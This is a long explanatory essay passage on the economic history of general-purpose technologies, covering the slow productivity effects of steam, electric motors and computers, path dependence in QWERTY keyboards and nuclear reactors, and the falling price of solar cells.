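Steam added almost nothing to productivity before 1830 because Britain used so little of it. Steam power did not match water power until that year, when each supplied 160,000 horsepower. Steam engines made up about 1.5 percent of the country's capital stock at the time. Even in 1870, mines and cotton mills used almost half of all steam power, while farms and most services apart from transport used hardly any.

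Crafts puts steam's greatest effect about 80 years after Watt's engine, while the abstract of the published article, *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004), gives "about a hundred years". Both figures fit the same estimates, since the peak period of 1850 to 1870 began 81 years after Watt's patent of 1769 and ended 101 years after it. Counting from Newcomen's engine of 1712 gives about 140 to 160 years. The date of the peak also depends heavily on the railways, which supplied two thirds of steam's contribution at its height. The contribution of stationary engines was still rising after 1870.

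In the estimates Crafts used for comparison, computers, software and telecommunications equipment added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth in output per hour in American business outside farming between 1974 and 1990. Steam never added as much. Part of the difference arises because American statisticians adjust computer prices for improvements in quality, and nobody has done the same for steam engines. Crafts reckons that the adjustment adds a little less than 0.2 points in total. Without it the figure would be about 0.5, still above steam's highest.

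These estimates leave out *spillovers*, the productivity gains that a technology makes possible in firms that neither produce it nor pay for the gain. Crafts thinks steam had few before 1850. The great textile inventions, for instance, were originally for machines that ran on other kinds of power. Later spillovers may have been larger. The American Corliss engine, which reached Britain in 1861, delivered smoother power with less fuel, which may have helped manufacturers build larger factories and cluster in cities. Counting such gains would strengthen the finding that steam's main effect came late. Crafts is less sure how it would change the comparison with computers, because the estimates leave out their spillovers too.

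A rough calculation suggests that spillovers from steam would have to be very large to change the ranking. Steam would have needed to contribute another 0.3 points a year in 1850–1870 to reach 0.68. British total factor productivity was growing by about 0.75 points a year then, and direct improvements to engines and railways already account for 0.2 of this. Spillovers would therefore have to explain more than half of the remaining growth.

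Growth accounting also doesn't measure how much poorer Britain would have been without steam, since people who put money into engines and railways could have invested it in something else. Historians estimate that loss using *social savings*, the extra cost of doing the same work with the next best technology. *Productivity Growth in the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2002) gives two examples. G. N. von Tunzelmann estimated that British national income in 1800 would have been only about 0.1 percent lower without Watt's engine. G. R. Hawke put the saving from railways in England and Wales in 1850 at £9.7 million, or just under 2 percent of British GDP.

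### Electric motors and the redesign of the factory

Economists most often compare computers with electricity, largely because of *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990). Paul David, an economic historian, pointed out that an observer in 1900 could have complained of seeing dynamos (electrical generators) everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Thomas Edison had begun selling electric power in 1882, but in 1899 only about 3 percent of American homes had electric light, and electric motors made up less than 5 percent of the capacity for driving factory machines.

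*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories distributed power. One large engine turned iron or steel shafts, usually three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion from the shafts to the machines, and more belts passed through holes in the floors to the storeys above. The whole system ran all day, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a main shaft broke, work stopped across a whole room or the whole factory. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order in which the work was done.

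Manufacturers first used electricity to turn these shafts. They replaced the steam engine with a large motor and left everything else alone. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way, with power from a dam upriver. A mill could now use cheap power from a distant source, but the work inside went on much as before.

In the 1890s some firms began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A manager could shut down one workshop while the others kept running. The new arrangement typically saved 20 to 25 percent of the coal, but fuel for power was only 0.5 to 3 percent of the cost of making a product, so even a 25 percent saving cut total costs by less than 1 percent. A manufacturer with a working steam plant had little reason to scrap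 it for such a small saving.

The large gains came when firms gave every machine its own motor and got rid of the shafts. Machines could then stand anywhere, so managers arranged them in the order of the work, and materials needed less handling. Removing the belts made room for overhead cranes, skylights and better lighting. Factories no longer needed heavy roofs to hold up the shafting, and could spread out on one floor. Being able to put power anywhere in the factory was now more valuable than saving coal. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports that output often rose by 20 to 30 percent or more after they adopted electric drive, with the same floor space, machines and workers.

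Devine's figures for American manufacturing show how long such gains took to reach the whole industry. The last two columns are indexed so that 1879 = 100.

| Year | Electric motors' share of factory drive | Output per hour of labour | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power rose more than tenfold, while output per hour grew by only 28 percent. Over the next ten years, the share rose by half and output per hour grew by 72 percent. This faster growth was hard to predict from the adoption figures, which don't distinguish between a motor that turns an old shaft and motors in a redesigned factory. A separate motor for each machine became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

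Total factor productivity rose just as sharply. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that in American manufacturing it grew by less than 1 percent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 percent a year between 1919 and 1929. David attributes about half of the increase in the growth rate to electric motors. David and Wright also emphasise the rising cost of labour. War and then legislation ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 the hourly wage of industrial workers was 50 to 70 percent higher, relative to other prices, than ten years before. Higher wages gave employers a reason to hire more carefully, keep experienced workers and use them better.

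The economic historian Richard Langlois doubts that electricity deserves even this much credit. In a passage in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2023), he notes that productivity growth in the 1920s was spread widely across sectors, and he would rather attribute it to America's tolerance for creative destruction, the replacement of old firms and methods by new ones. David and Wright report that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, and they conclude that there was a common cause. But electricity, high wages and tolerant institutions all reached nearly every industry, so the breadth of the growth doesn't show which of them mattered most. David and Wright also find that industries that electrified more tended to get more output from their capital. This is better evidence for electricity, but it is only a correlation, and prosperous industries may have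 been the ones that could afford new factories.

Crafts (2002) estimates that electricity added 0.54 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker between 1899 and 1929, compared with 0.24 for steam in Britain between 1830 and 1860. This comparison overstates electricity's advantage, because its figure includes 0.24 points for spillovers from the redesign of factories, while steam's includes no spillovers. Without them, electricity's contribution is 0.30, only slightly more than steam's. Electricity was certainly quicker, since its largest effect came about 40 years after the first commercial power stations.

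### The Solow paradox

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." This soon became known as the Solow paradox. According to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth*, in Issues in Science and Technology, American output per hour grew by 3.4 percent a year between 1948 and 1973 but by only 1.2 percent a year between 1979 and 1997, when firms were buying computers in large numbers. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) shows an even steeper fall in total factor productivity growth, from 1.45 percent a year between 1929 and 1966 to 0.04 percent between 1966 and 1989.

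David sorted the explanations into three groups. Some economists blamed the statistics, which are bad at capturing new products and improvements in quality. Others thought enthusiasts had oversold computers or exaggerated how much firms were spending on them. David himself argued that the gains were real but that the transition would take decades, as it had with electricity.

Daniel Sichel made the case about spending with simple arithmetic. Between 1987 and 1993 the stock of computer hardware in use grew by about 17 percent a year and the stock of software by about 15 percent. These are high growth rates, but hardware earned only about 0.9 percent of national income and software about 0.7 percent. Their joint contribution to growth was therefore

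$$0.009 \times 17 + 0.007 \times 15 \approx 0.26 \text{ points a year}$$

Any technology that starts small faces this limit, as steam did before 1830. David accepts that the arithmetic explains why computers added little, but he doesn't think it explains why productivity growth in the rest of the economy had almost disappeared.

David argues that computers raise productivity only when combined with other changes, including new equipment, skills, forms of organisation, laws and habits. Firms must pay for these changes before they benefit, and some of the money goes into experiments that fail. He warns that the economic effects may even be negative for a time during such a transition, and that recovery is not guaranteed.

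### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson applied a similar argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019), and later developed it into a model called the productivity J-curve. In this model, a general-purpose technology requires a lot of investment in assets that are hard to measure, such as new procedures, training and software that a firm writes for itself. While firms build these assets, the statistics include the workers' hours but leave out much of what they produce. Later, the assets help to make goods that the statistics do include. Measured productivity therefore dips below its true level and then rises above it, tracing a J shape.

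Suppose a firm has 100 workers, each making one unit of goods a year. In years 1 and 2, it takes ten of them off production to reorganise the work around a new technology. Each year a worker spends on this adds 0.2 units to output in every later year. For simplicity, we value that year of work at the one unit of goods the worker would otherwise have made.

| Year | Goods (measured) | Reorganisation (unmeasured) | True output | Measured growth | True growth |
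|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 92 | 10 | 102 | +2% | +2% |
| 3 | 104 | 0 | 104 | +13% | +2% |
| 4 | 104 | 0 | 104 | 0% | 0% |

The firm employs 100 people throughout, so output per worker grows at the same rate as output. In year 1 the statistics show a 10 percent fall in productivity that didn't happen. In year 3 they show a gain more than six times as large as the true one. Growth accounting would also count the extra four units as total factor productivity, because nobody recorded the investment that produced them. They belong under capital, since they are a return on 20 worker-years of investment.

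Measured growth is distorted when the amount of unmeasured investment changes. If the firm kept ten workers on reorganisation every year, its measured output would stay ten units too low, but measured growth would soon be close to true growth. So the model predicts a dip when firms start to reorganise and a boom when they slow down or stop. A technology that requires constant reorganisation might not produce a clear dip or boom.

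The first half of the curve looks the same whether or not the investment will succeed, which limits the model's use in forecasting. If the reorganisation in the example had been a complete waste, measured output would still have dropped to 90 in the first year and returned to 100 in the third. A period of weak productivity is therefore poor evidence that a boom is coming. Forecasters need separate evidence that firms are building something valuable, for instance that investors value the firms at much more than their buildings and machines are worth.

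Electrification can't have started the decline in output per unit of capital in American factories, because Devine's series shows it falling from 1879 onwards, before any factory had an electric motor. Electrification may have prolonged the decline, since some firms were adding motors to plants that still had their old equipment. The 30 percent fall between 1899 and 1919, and the rise of half that followed, are therefore not clear evidence of a J-curve.

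### Were computers slow at all?

Crafts's *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* takes the opposite view of computers. It argues that computing and telecommunications already contributed substantially to growth before 1995, and that the real puzzle is why economists expected more sooner. It puts the contribution at 0.68 percentage points a year over the period in which Solow made his remark. This is higher than Sichel's 0.26 partly because it also counts telecommunications equipment and the productivity gains of the firms that made the technology. By 1996–2001 the contribution had reached 1.79 points a year. The increase since 1991–1995 was large enough to account for all of the acceleration in American output per hour between the two periods.

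American output per hour grew by only 1.36 percent a year between 1974 and 1990. Computing and telecommunications supplied half of that growth, and the weakening was in everything else. Crafts and David are thus mostly answering different questions. Crafts explains how much computers added, and he seems right that it was a lot for a young technology. David asks why total growth collapsed despite this contribution, and the size of the contribution doesn't explain that.

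The disagreement matters when these cases are used as a reference class. If "slow" means that a technology takes several decades to add as much to growth as steam did at its best, computers don't qualify, and the estimate from Laplace's rule drops from 80 percent to 60. If "slow" means that people waited a long time for total productivity growth to pick up, all three technologies qualify. The second definition is closer to what most people want to know, but it mixes the technology's effect with everything else going on in the economy.

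Crafts also thinks the wait has shortened with each technology, from about 80 years for steam to about 40 for electricity and less for computers. The trend seems clear, though the exact numbers depend on when one starts counting. However, a shorter wait does not guarantee a long boom. David and Wright credit the factory changes of the 1920s with starting an era of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. The computer boom of the 1990s and 2000s faded after about ten years, and Krugman (2026), in *AI and the Pitfalls of Innovation*, argues that people who look to electrification for guidance should give this disappointment equal weight.

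### Three causes of delay

The delays had at least three causes: the new technology was still poor, the changes it depended on had not yet happened, and the old technology kept improving. All three could operate at once, but their importance varied greatly between technologies.

For steam, poor technology was probably the largest obstacle. In Crafts's benchmark, a textile mill in a district with cheap coal, a year's steam power cost £20.4 per horsepower in 1800 and the same in 1830. It fell to £13.4 by 1850 and £8.0 by 1870. The Cornish engineers had shown decades earlier that high pressure saved fuel, but it did not pay in textile mills until engineers developed a better boiler, the Lancashire boiler, in the early 1840s. By Crafts's figures, coal use fell to about 5 pounds per horsepower-hour with high pressure in the mid-nineteenth century and to 2 in the early twentieth. (His working paper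 gives these amounts per year, which must be a slip for per hour.)

Missing complements mattered less for steam in factories. Devine points out that manufacturers who switched from water to steam kept the same shafts and belts, so they did not have to redesign the building. Once steam was cheap enough, they could simply buy an engine. Railways needed more, because a locomotive was useless without track, and by 1855 Britain had invested the equivalent of 30 percent of a year's GDP in them. Even so, railways had their greatest measured effect within about forty years of the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester line in 1830.

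With electricity the order of importance was reversed. Frank Sprague was selling reliable motors of up to 15 horsepower by 1886, and engineers were debating whether to give each machine its own motor by 1895. Most factories then waited another quarter of a century for the other things they needed:

- Toolmakers had to redesign their machines. In 1904 several of the largest makers of lathes had adapted only 30 percent of their range to run on individual motors.
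- Power had to become cheap and widely available. In 1909 factories still generated the electricity for 64 percent of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 they were buying it for 57 percent.
- Somebody had to know how to use the motors. From 1905 the electricity company in Detroit lent them to manufacturers and sent engineers to install them at no charge.
- Old factories had to wear out. Few owners would write off equipment that still worked, so the new layout spread mainly through new buildings. The boom of the 1920s produced many of these, but a shoe factory in Maine was still using a motor to turn its overhead shafts in 1962.

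Computers seem closer to electricity than to steam in this respect. Their price and performance improved faster than those of any steam engine, so poor hardware probably didn't hold them back for long. The skills, organisations and laws that David lists are a more plausible explanation, but a harder one to test, because nobody has counted reorganised offices as Devine counted motors.

The third cause was competition from older technologies, which is easy to overlook because people who study a new technology tend to measure its progress against its own past. Between 1760 and 1800 the cost of steam power fell by almost 40 percent, yet British industry added 50,000 horsepower of water wheels and only 30,000 of steam. Water power continued to grow until about 1870. In the United States the cost of water power was also falling quickly, and steam became cheaper for manufacturers in most places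 only in the 1850s. Watt's engine also had to compete with the older Newcomen steam engine. *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann) counts 616 Newcomen engines built between 1775 and 1800, compared with 479 by Boulton and Watt. Newcomen engines were less efficient, but local craftsmen could build them, and where coal was cheap they were often good enough.

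A new technology can raise demand for the one it will eventually replace. Jason Crawford, who uses these delays to argue that the transition to AI will take decades, gives the example of horses (Roots of Progress, 2024). Railways took over long journeys, but horses still carried goods between the station and the farm or house, and this work increased as rail traffic grew. The American agricultural census of 1860 noted an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" and said that railways tended to raise both their number and their value. On farms, steam engines were unsuitable for most work because their weight damaged the soil. Horses were still pulling ploughs two hundred years after Newcomen's engine, and farmers began to replace them in large numbers only when the internal combustion engine made a lighter tractor possible.

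## Typewriter keyboards, nuclear reactors and the lasting effect of early choices

Horses kept pulling ploughs because no machine could yet do the job as well. A design can also last because so many people already use it that newcomers are better off joining them than picking a rival. Economists call this *lock-in*, a state in which no single user would gain by switching to another design, even one that might be better. It is an extreme form of path dependence, and it matters for which designs and uses win. The standard example is the QWERTY typewriter keyboard, and economists have argued for forty years about whether it was a mistake.

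### How QWERTY became the standard

David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, traced the QWERTY layout to Christopher Latham Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who applied for a typewriter patent in 1867. David counted Sholes as the fifty-second man to invent the typewriter, so somebody else would probably have built one without him, though perhaps with a different key layout.

Sholes began with the letters in alphabetical order. Each letter sat on the end of a metal typebar, which swung up and struck the paper from below. Neighbouring typebars tended to jam when the typist hit their keys in quick succession, and the typist could not see the result without lifting the carriage. Sholes rearranged the keys by trial and error to reduce the jams. Language Log's *QWERTY forever* notes that some accounts link the layout to the telegraph instead. In 1873 his backer, James Densmore, placed the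 machine with the arms maker Remington, whose mechanics made the last few changes.

One of these changes moved the R to the top row. David suggests that this let salesmen impress customers by quickly typing TYPE WRITER from a single row. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, calculated that random placement would put all seven letters used in "typewriter" in the top row only about once in 5,000 times. That makes pure chance unlikely, although people only thought to do the calculation because they had noticed the word.

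Remington's machine cost $125 and sold poorly at first. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had at most about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters. Rival firms then brought out machines that had no typebars and so did not need Sholes's layout. Two of them, the Hammond and the Blickensderfer, used an "Ideal" keyboard with the letters DHIATENSOR in the home row, enough to write over 70 percent of English words. Yet between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of these machines began to offer QWERTY as an option.

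David attributes this to the spread of touch typing, which was developed on Remington's keyboard in the late 1880s. He names three conditions that together produced lock-in: technical interrelatedness, economies of scale and investment that is hard to reverse. The machine and the typist's skill were interrelated because neither was much use without the other. Employers therefore wanted the machine that most typists knew, and typists wanted to learn the layout that most employers had. This created economies of scale, since each new QWERTY typist or machine made the whole system cheaper to use. The investment in training was hard to reverse because typists could not easily unlearn a layout. Manufacturers could by then change their keys at little cost, so they adapted to the typists.

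Employers could have paid to retrain their staff, but a typist could then take the new skill to another firm. Railways meet the same three conditions. According to *Path Dependence*, new lines have nearly always used the same track gauge as the lines they connect to, even when their engineers preferred a different one.

### Arthur's model of two competing technologies

The economist W. Brian Arthur modelled how such a process can settle on one design. He described the model in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), and published the well-known version in 1989. In the model, two technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. People arrive one at a time, choose one and keep it. Half of them, the R-adopters, naturally prefer A, and the other half, the S-adopters, prefer B. Each technology becomes more valuable as more people adopt it, for instance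 because engineers learn from experience. An observer knows everything except the order in which people will arrive.

Here is an example with invented numbers, where $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology:

| | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| R-adopter | $49 + 2n_A$ | $40 + 2n_B$ |
| S-adopter | $40 + 2n_A$ | $49 + 2n_B$ |

1. At first, everyone chooses their favourite. A's lead, $d = n_A - n_B$, rises by one when an R-adopter arrives and falls by one when an S-adopter arrives. Both are equally likely, so the lead follows a random walk, like a running count of heads minus tails.
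2. An S-adopter starts with a preference for B worth 9, but A's lead is worth $2d$. Once A is five ahead, its lead is worth 10, and S-adopters choose A as well.
3. From then on everyone chooses A, and its lead can only grow. If B gets five ahead first, B takes the whole market in the same way.

The walk lasts 25 arrivals on average. Each technology starts with a 50 percent chance of winning. When A leads by $d$, its chance is $(5+d)/10$, so a lead of three raises it to 80 percent.

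Reversing the outcome quickly becomes expensive. When A's lead first reaches five, a payment of just over 1 would persuade the next S-adopter to choose B. After a hundred more adopters, the lead is 105 and the payment would have to exceed 201.

All this depends on payoffs that rise with adoption. If payoffs stayed constant, people would always choose their favourite and each technology would end up with about half the market. If payoffs fell, a technology that got ahead would become less attractive, which would also keep the shares balanced. Hydroelectric power has falling payoffs because the best dam sites are used first. In both cases the order in which people adopt has little effect on the final market shares, so an observer who knows people's preferences and payoffs can predict them.

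A technology can win even when a rival has more potential. Suppose everyone has the same preferences, and technology A is worth 10 at first and gains 1 with each adoption, while B is worth only 8 but gains 2. The first person chooses A, which makes A more attractive to the second, and nobody ever tries B. After 20 adoptions A is worth 30, but B would have been worth 48 if the same 20 people had chosen it. A forecaster could have predicted that A would win, but only by comparing the technologies' initial values and ignoring what they might become.

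### How soon the winner becomes predictable

David compares the competition between keyboards to drawing balls from an urn. In the simplest version, the Pólya urn, one starts with a red ball and a black ball, then repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. Each draw makes that colour more likely to come up again.

After two draws, the chance that both new balls are red is $\tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{2}{3} = \tfrac{1}{3}$. The chance that both are black is also a third, which leaves a third for one of each. The same pattern holds for any number of draws. A particular sequence of $n$ draws with $k$ reds has probability $k!(n-k)!/(n+1)!$, and there are $n!/(k!(n-k)!)$ such sequences, so

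$$P(k \text{ reds in } n \text{ draws}) = \frac{1}{n+1}$$

Every value of $k$ is equally likely. In the long run the share of red balls settles toward one value, but before the first draw that value is as likely to be near 5 percent as near 50 or 95 percent.

The early draws remove most of this uncertainty. If $r$ of the first $n$ new balls are red, the expected final share of red is

$$m = \frac{r+1}{n+2}, \qquad \text{with standard deviation } \sqrt{\frac{m(1-m)}{n+3}}$$

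The formula for $m$ is the same as Laplace's rule of succession, because in both cases every share is equally likely at the start.

| Balls added | Red among them | Expected final share of red | Standard deviation | Chance that red ends above half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 89% |
| 100 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.05 | over 99.99% |

Nobody can forecast the winner at the start, but after a hundred draws it is nearly certain, however long the process continues.

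The simple urn usually ends with a mixture of colours, so it describes a lasting lead and not complete lock-in. Lock-in requires stronger feedback. Suppose the chance of adding a colour is proportional to the *square* of the number of balls of that colour. With 71 red and 31 black balls, the chance that the next ball is red rises from 70 to 84 percent, and in the long run one colour's share approaches 100 percent. Arthur and two colleagues proved a general theorem of this kind, which David used to argue that one keyboard was bound to win, though nobody could have known which.

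A real market is harder to predict than an urn because the forecaster has to guess how strong the feedback is, and a new competitor can enter at any time.

### Was QWERTY a mistake?

David concluded that the typewriter industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He pointed to the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in the 1930s. Apple's advertising claimed it let people type 20 to 40 percent faster. David also cited wartime US Navy experiments in which the faster typing repaid the cost of retraining within ten days of full-time work.

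Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) replied in *The Fable of the Keys* that there was virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's keyboard. In the Navy's study, typists' skill reportedly improved eleven times as fast when they retrained on Dvorak's keyboard as when they practised on the standard one. This study is particularly weak. Its author was Lieutenant Commander August Dvorak himself, who stood to earn money from the patent.

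A fair test has to give both groups extra practice, since almost anyone types faster after more training. Earl Strong ran one for the US government's General Services Administration in 1956. According to *Dvorak keyboard layout*, he first retrained QWERTY typists on the Dvorak keyboard until they regained their old speed, which took 100 hours. He then trained them further alongside equally skilled typists who practised on QWERTY. The Dvorak group typed no faster and made more mistakes, and Strong advised the government not to switch. But the test had only 20 typists, so it could easily have missed a small advantage. Dvorak's supporters also accuse Liebowitz and Margolis of leaving out relevant facts about Strong, according to Interesting Thing of the Day's *The Dvorak keyboard layout*.

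Other studies suggest that the Dvorak keyboard is slightly faster. Liebowitz and Margolis cite three that found advantages of 2.3, 5 and 6.2 percent, which they regard as no clear advantage. In *The Standard and Dvorak Keyboards Revisited*, West (1998) had eight experienced QWERTY typists type common pairs of letters on both keyboards and found a 4 percent advantage for Dvorak. The gains and samples are small, but every result favors Dvorak. Kay (2011) argued that an advantage of even a few percent should be enough to win in a normal competitive market, so something must have been blocking the change.

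The cost of retraining may be enough to explain why QWERTY has lasted. *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* gives the rule that people should switch only if the present value of the future gains exceeds the cost of switching. With Strong's 100 hours of retraining and West's 4 percent gain, a professional who types for 1,000 hours a year could do the same work in about 962 hours, and would recover the retraining time in 2.6 years. Somebody who types for 250 hours a year would need more than ten years. If Apple's lower figure of 20 percent were right, the professional would recover the time in about seven months. Even at 4 percent, some professionals would benefit from switching, but only if their present and future employers all had Dvorak machines.

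Later research has also improved the reputation of Sholes's design. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) reports a test that Kay published in 2013. He counted how often two consecutive letters in a word of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, a book of about 145,000 words, would have had adjacent typebars in Sholes's machine. He found 146 cases with QWERTY, compared with 2,358 if the machine had used the Dvorak layout. Sholes seems to have found a layout that nearly eliminated jams between adjacent typebars. Densmore was already getting used to a new keyboard in November 1872, when he wrote to his stepson that it was better "to have them all alike".

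Galbraith and Kay conclude that QWERTY's success was neither an accident of history nor an example of path dependence. The first claim is well supported for the 1870s, when the layout solved a real problem, but it doesn't explain why manufacturers of machines without typebars adopted QWERTY twenty years later. David argued that the layout outlived its original purpose because people had learned it, and he never claimed that Sholes arranged the keys at random. In 2011 Kay had found that QWERTY was close to the best available solution in 1873, and he thought then that this supported David and Arthur.

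Their best argument against path dependence comes from computers. Anyone can now rearrange a keyboard in software, yet almost everybody keeps QWERTY. This proves little about experienced typists, who would still need hours of retraining. But beginners have nothing to unlearn, and a young person who mostly uses their own laptop could easily start with Dvorak. Few do, which suggests that they see little to gain or have never considered it. Galbraith and Kay also argue that QWERTY makes better use of alternating hands than Dvorak does, but they base this on only fifteen common letter combinations.

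### Three degrees of path dependence

Much of this dispute is about what path dependence has to involve. In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis distinguished three degrees of it:

- In first-degree path dependence, an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. Arthur imagines an island where the first drivers happen to keep to one side of the road. Everybody has to follow them, but the other side would have been no better.
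- In second-degree path dependence, people come to regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. A Cornish mine owner who bought a Watt engine in 1790 could not have known that high-pressure engines would soon use much less coal.
- In third-degree path dependence, the outcome is bad and people could have avoided it, because they knew of a better option and had a practical way to get it.

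Liebowitz and Margolis argue that only third-degree path dependence is a market failure, and they doubt that it is common, because the owner of a better design can make money by persuading people to switch. They object that David uses a "sterile model of competition" with no advertising, rental, guarantees or loss-leader prices (quoted in Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys*, 2021). Arthur left such tactics out deliberately. He assumed that nobody owned the technologies or could set their price, and noted that this does not hold for patented ones. Such tactics can work, as when Detroit's electricity company lent motors to factories that were reluctant to buy them.

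Economists need to distinguish the three degrees to judge whether governments should choose standards. Someone who only wants to predict which design people will use in twenty years can largely ignore the distinction, because an early lead can last whether or not the leading design is the best. The relative quality of the designs still matters, because it determines how large a lead a better design can overcome. QWERTY has remained the standard even though an alternative is probably a few percent better, but that doesn't show that a standard could last if an alternative were 40 percent better.

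### Light-water reactors

Nuclear power may be a more serious example, because the competing designs differed more. A reactor needs a coolant to carry away its heat, and most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium. In a light-water reactor, ordinary water does both jobs. Its main rivals in the 1950s were the gas-cooled reactors with graphite moderators that Britain and France built, and Canada's heavy-water reactors. Heavy water is a form of water that absorbs fewer neutrons. Engineers were also trying liquid sodium as a coolant.

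Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, attributes the success of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's reactor programme, wanted a compact and reliable engine for submarines. He chose pressurised water for the first nuclear submarine, the *Nautilus*, launched in 1954. The Navy tried sodium cooling in its second, the *Seawolf*, but soon replaced that reactor with a water-cooled one. The first full-scale civilian nuclear power station in the United States, which opened at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, in 1957, used a design that came out of the Navy's work on an aircraft carrier. Cowan argues that light water was already entrenched by the time other designs were ready for the commercial market.

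Britain opened its gas-cooled power station at Calder Hall in 1956, a year before Shippingport. In the first years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. A forecaster who counted only power stations would have wrongly predicted that they would, because most of the experience with light water was in the Navy.

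Cowan reports that light water "is considered inferior" to other technologies, and there are technical reasons for this view. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors produced steam at about 540°C, compared with about 280°C in a typical light-water plant. With a condenser at 30°C, Carnot's formula limits efficiency to 63 percent for the hotter steam and 45 percent for the cooler. Actual efficiencies are about 41 and 33 percent. Heavy-water reactors can run on natural uranium, which saves the expense of enrichment, and can refuel without shutting down.

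But these advantages don't show that either rival would have produced cheaper electricity. Most of the cost of nuclear power comes from building the plant, so saving fuel helps less than one might expect. Factory owners had also found that fuel savings were of limited help when they first replaced steam engines with electric motors. Britain's later gas-cooled reactors also proved very hard to build. The utility ordered the first, Dungeness B, in 1965, but the plant supplied no electricity until 1983.

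In 1969 France gave up its own gas-cooled design in favour of light water. Light water may have been better all along, or American spending may have made it better by then, as Arthur's model would predict. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing what gas-cooled reactors would have cost after equally heavy investment, which they never received. Cowan's evidence is therefore stronger on why light water got ahead than on whether the world chose the wrong reactor.

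The Navy's decision also differed from the small random events in Arthur's model because it was a deliberate choice by a very large customer, and outsiders could see it. But the Navy was choosing an engine for submarines, where compactness matters far more than in a power station. Early customers with unusual needs can thus shape a technology for everyone who comes later, much as video gamers did when they paid for the development of chips that turned out to suit neural networks.

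### What a forecaster can look for

A forecaster should first check whether each adoption of a design makes it more attractive to the next user. High sales alone don't show this, since people may be buying the better product. Stronger evidence is that customers buy the leading design even though they prefer a rival, as the S-adopters do once A is five ahead. Another sign is that competitors pay to become compatible with the leader. By that test, an observer could have recognised QWERTY's victory between 1895 and 1905, when the makers of rival machines began to offer it.

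The next step is to compare the expense and effort of switching with the advantage of the best alternative, and to find out who would bear them. In the 1890s, switching keyboards was easy for typewriter manufacturers and hard for typists, so it was reasonable to expect the manufacturers to adapt. Switching can also become easier when others switch. A railway that would never change its gauge alone may do so when its neighbours change theirs. A large enough advantage eventually outweighs even great expense. American factories' heavy investment in shafts and belts delayed their move to electric motors by decades, but the owners did switch.

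It is harder to judge how far along the process is. Counting past sales can be misleading, because the feedback may begin later or in a different part of the system. The 5,000 or so QWERTY machines of 1880 would have practically settled the outcome if they had been balls in an urn, but touch typing had not yet begun, and most future typists had not learned any layout. The outcome can also remain open in one country after it is settled in another. In France the Adler typewriter had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901, when American manufacturers were already converging on that layout, but by 1911 it had the AZERTY keyboard that the French still use.

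## Computer chips, solar panels and trends that can be extrapolated

Forecasters may be able to estimate roughly how fast a technology will get cheaper even if they can't predict which keyboard or reactor design will win. Nobody planned solar cells' path from satellites to suburban roofs, but their price fell by about 10 percent a year after 1980. Computer chips improved even faster. Researchers have tested whether such trends help predict how fast and how smoothly performance will rise.

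### Solar cells from satellites to roofs

Daryl Chapin, Calvin Fuller and Gerald Pearson demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell at Bell Labs in 1954. Chapin had been looking for a way to power telephone equipment in hot, humid places, where batteries soon failed. The cell turned about 6 percent of sunlight into electricity and was much too expensive for the job. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) gives the price of a watt of solar capacity in 1956 as $256, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. The first practical use came in 1958 on Vanguard I, an American satellite. The price hardly mattered there, because satellites need little power and nobody can change their batteries.

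Gregory Nemet follows the later history in *How Solar Energy Became Cheap* (2019). In the 1970s firms sold solar cells for navigation buoys, offshore oil platforms and remote telephone relays, which otherwise needed regular battery replacements. Japanese electronics companies put small cells in pocket calculators, and in 1994 Japan began to subsidise solar roofs. A German law of 2000 guaranteed the owners of solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. Chinese manufacturers then built very large factories to meet the demand Germany had created. No single country led at every stage, and the engineers of 1954 could hardly have guessed who the later customers would be.

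By 2013 a watt of solar capacity cost $0.82. The price had fallen by a factor of about 2,330 in 57 years, halving roughly every five years.

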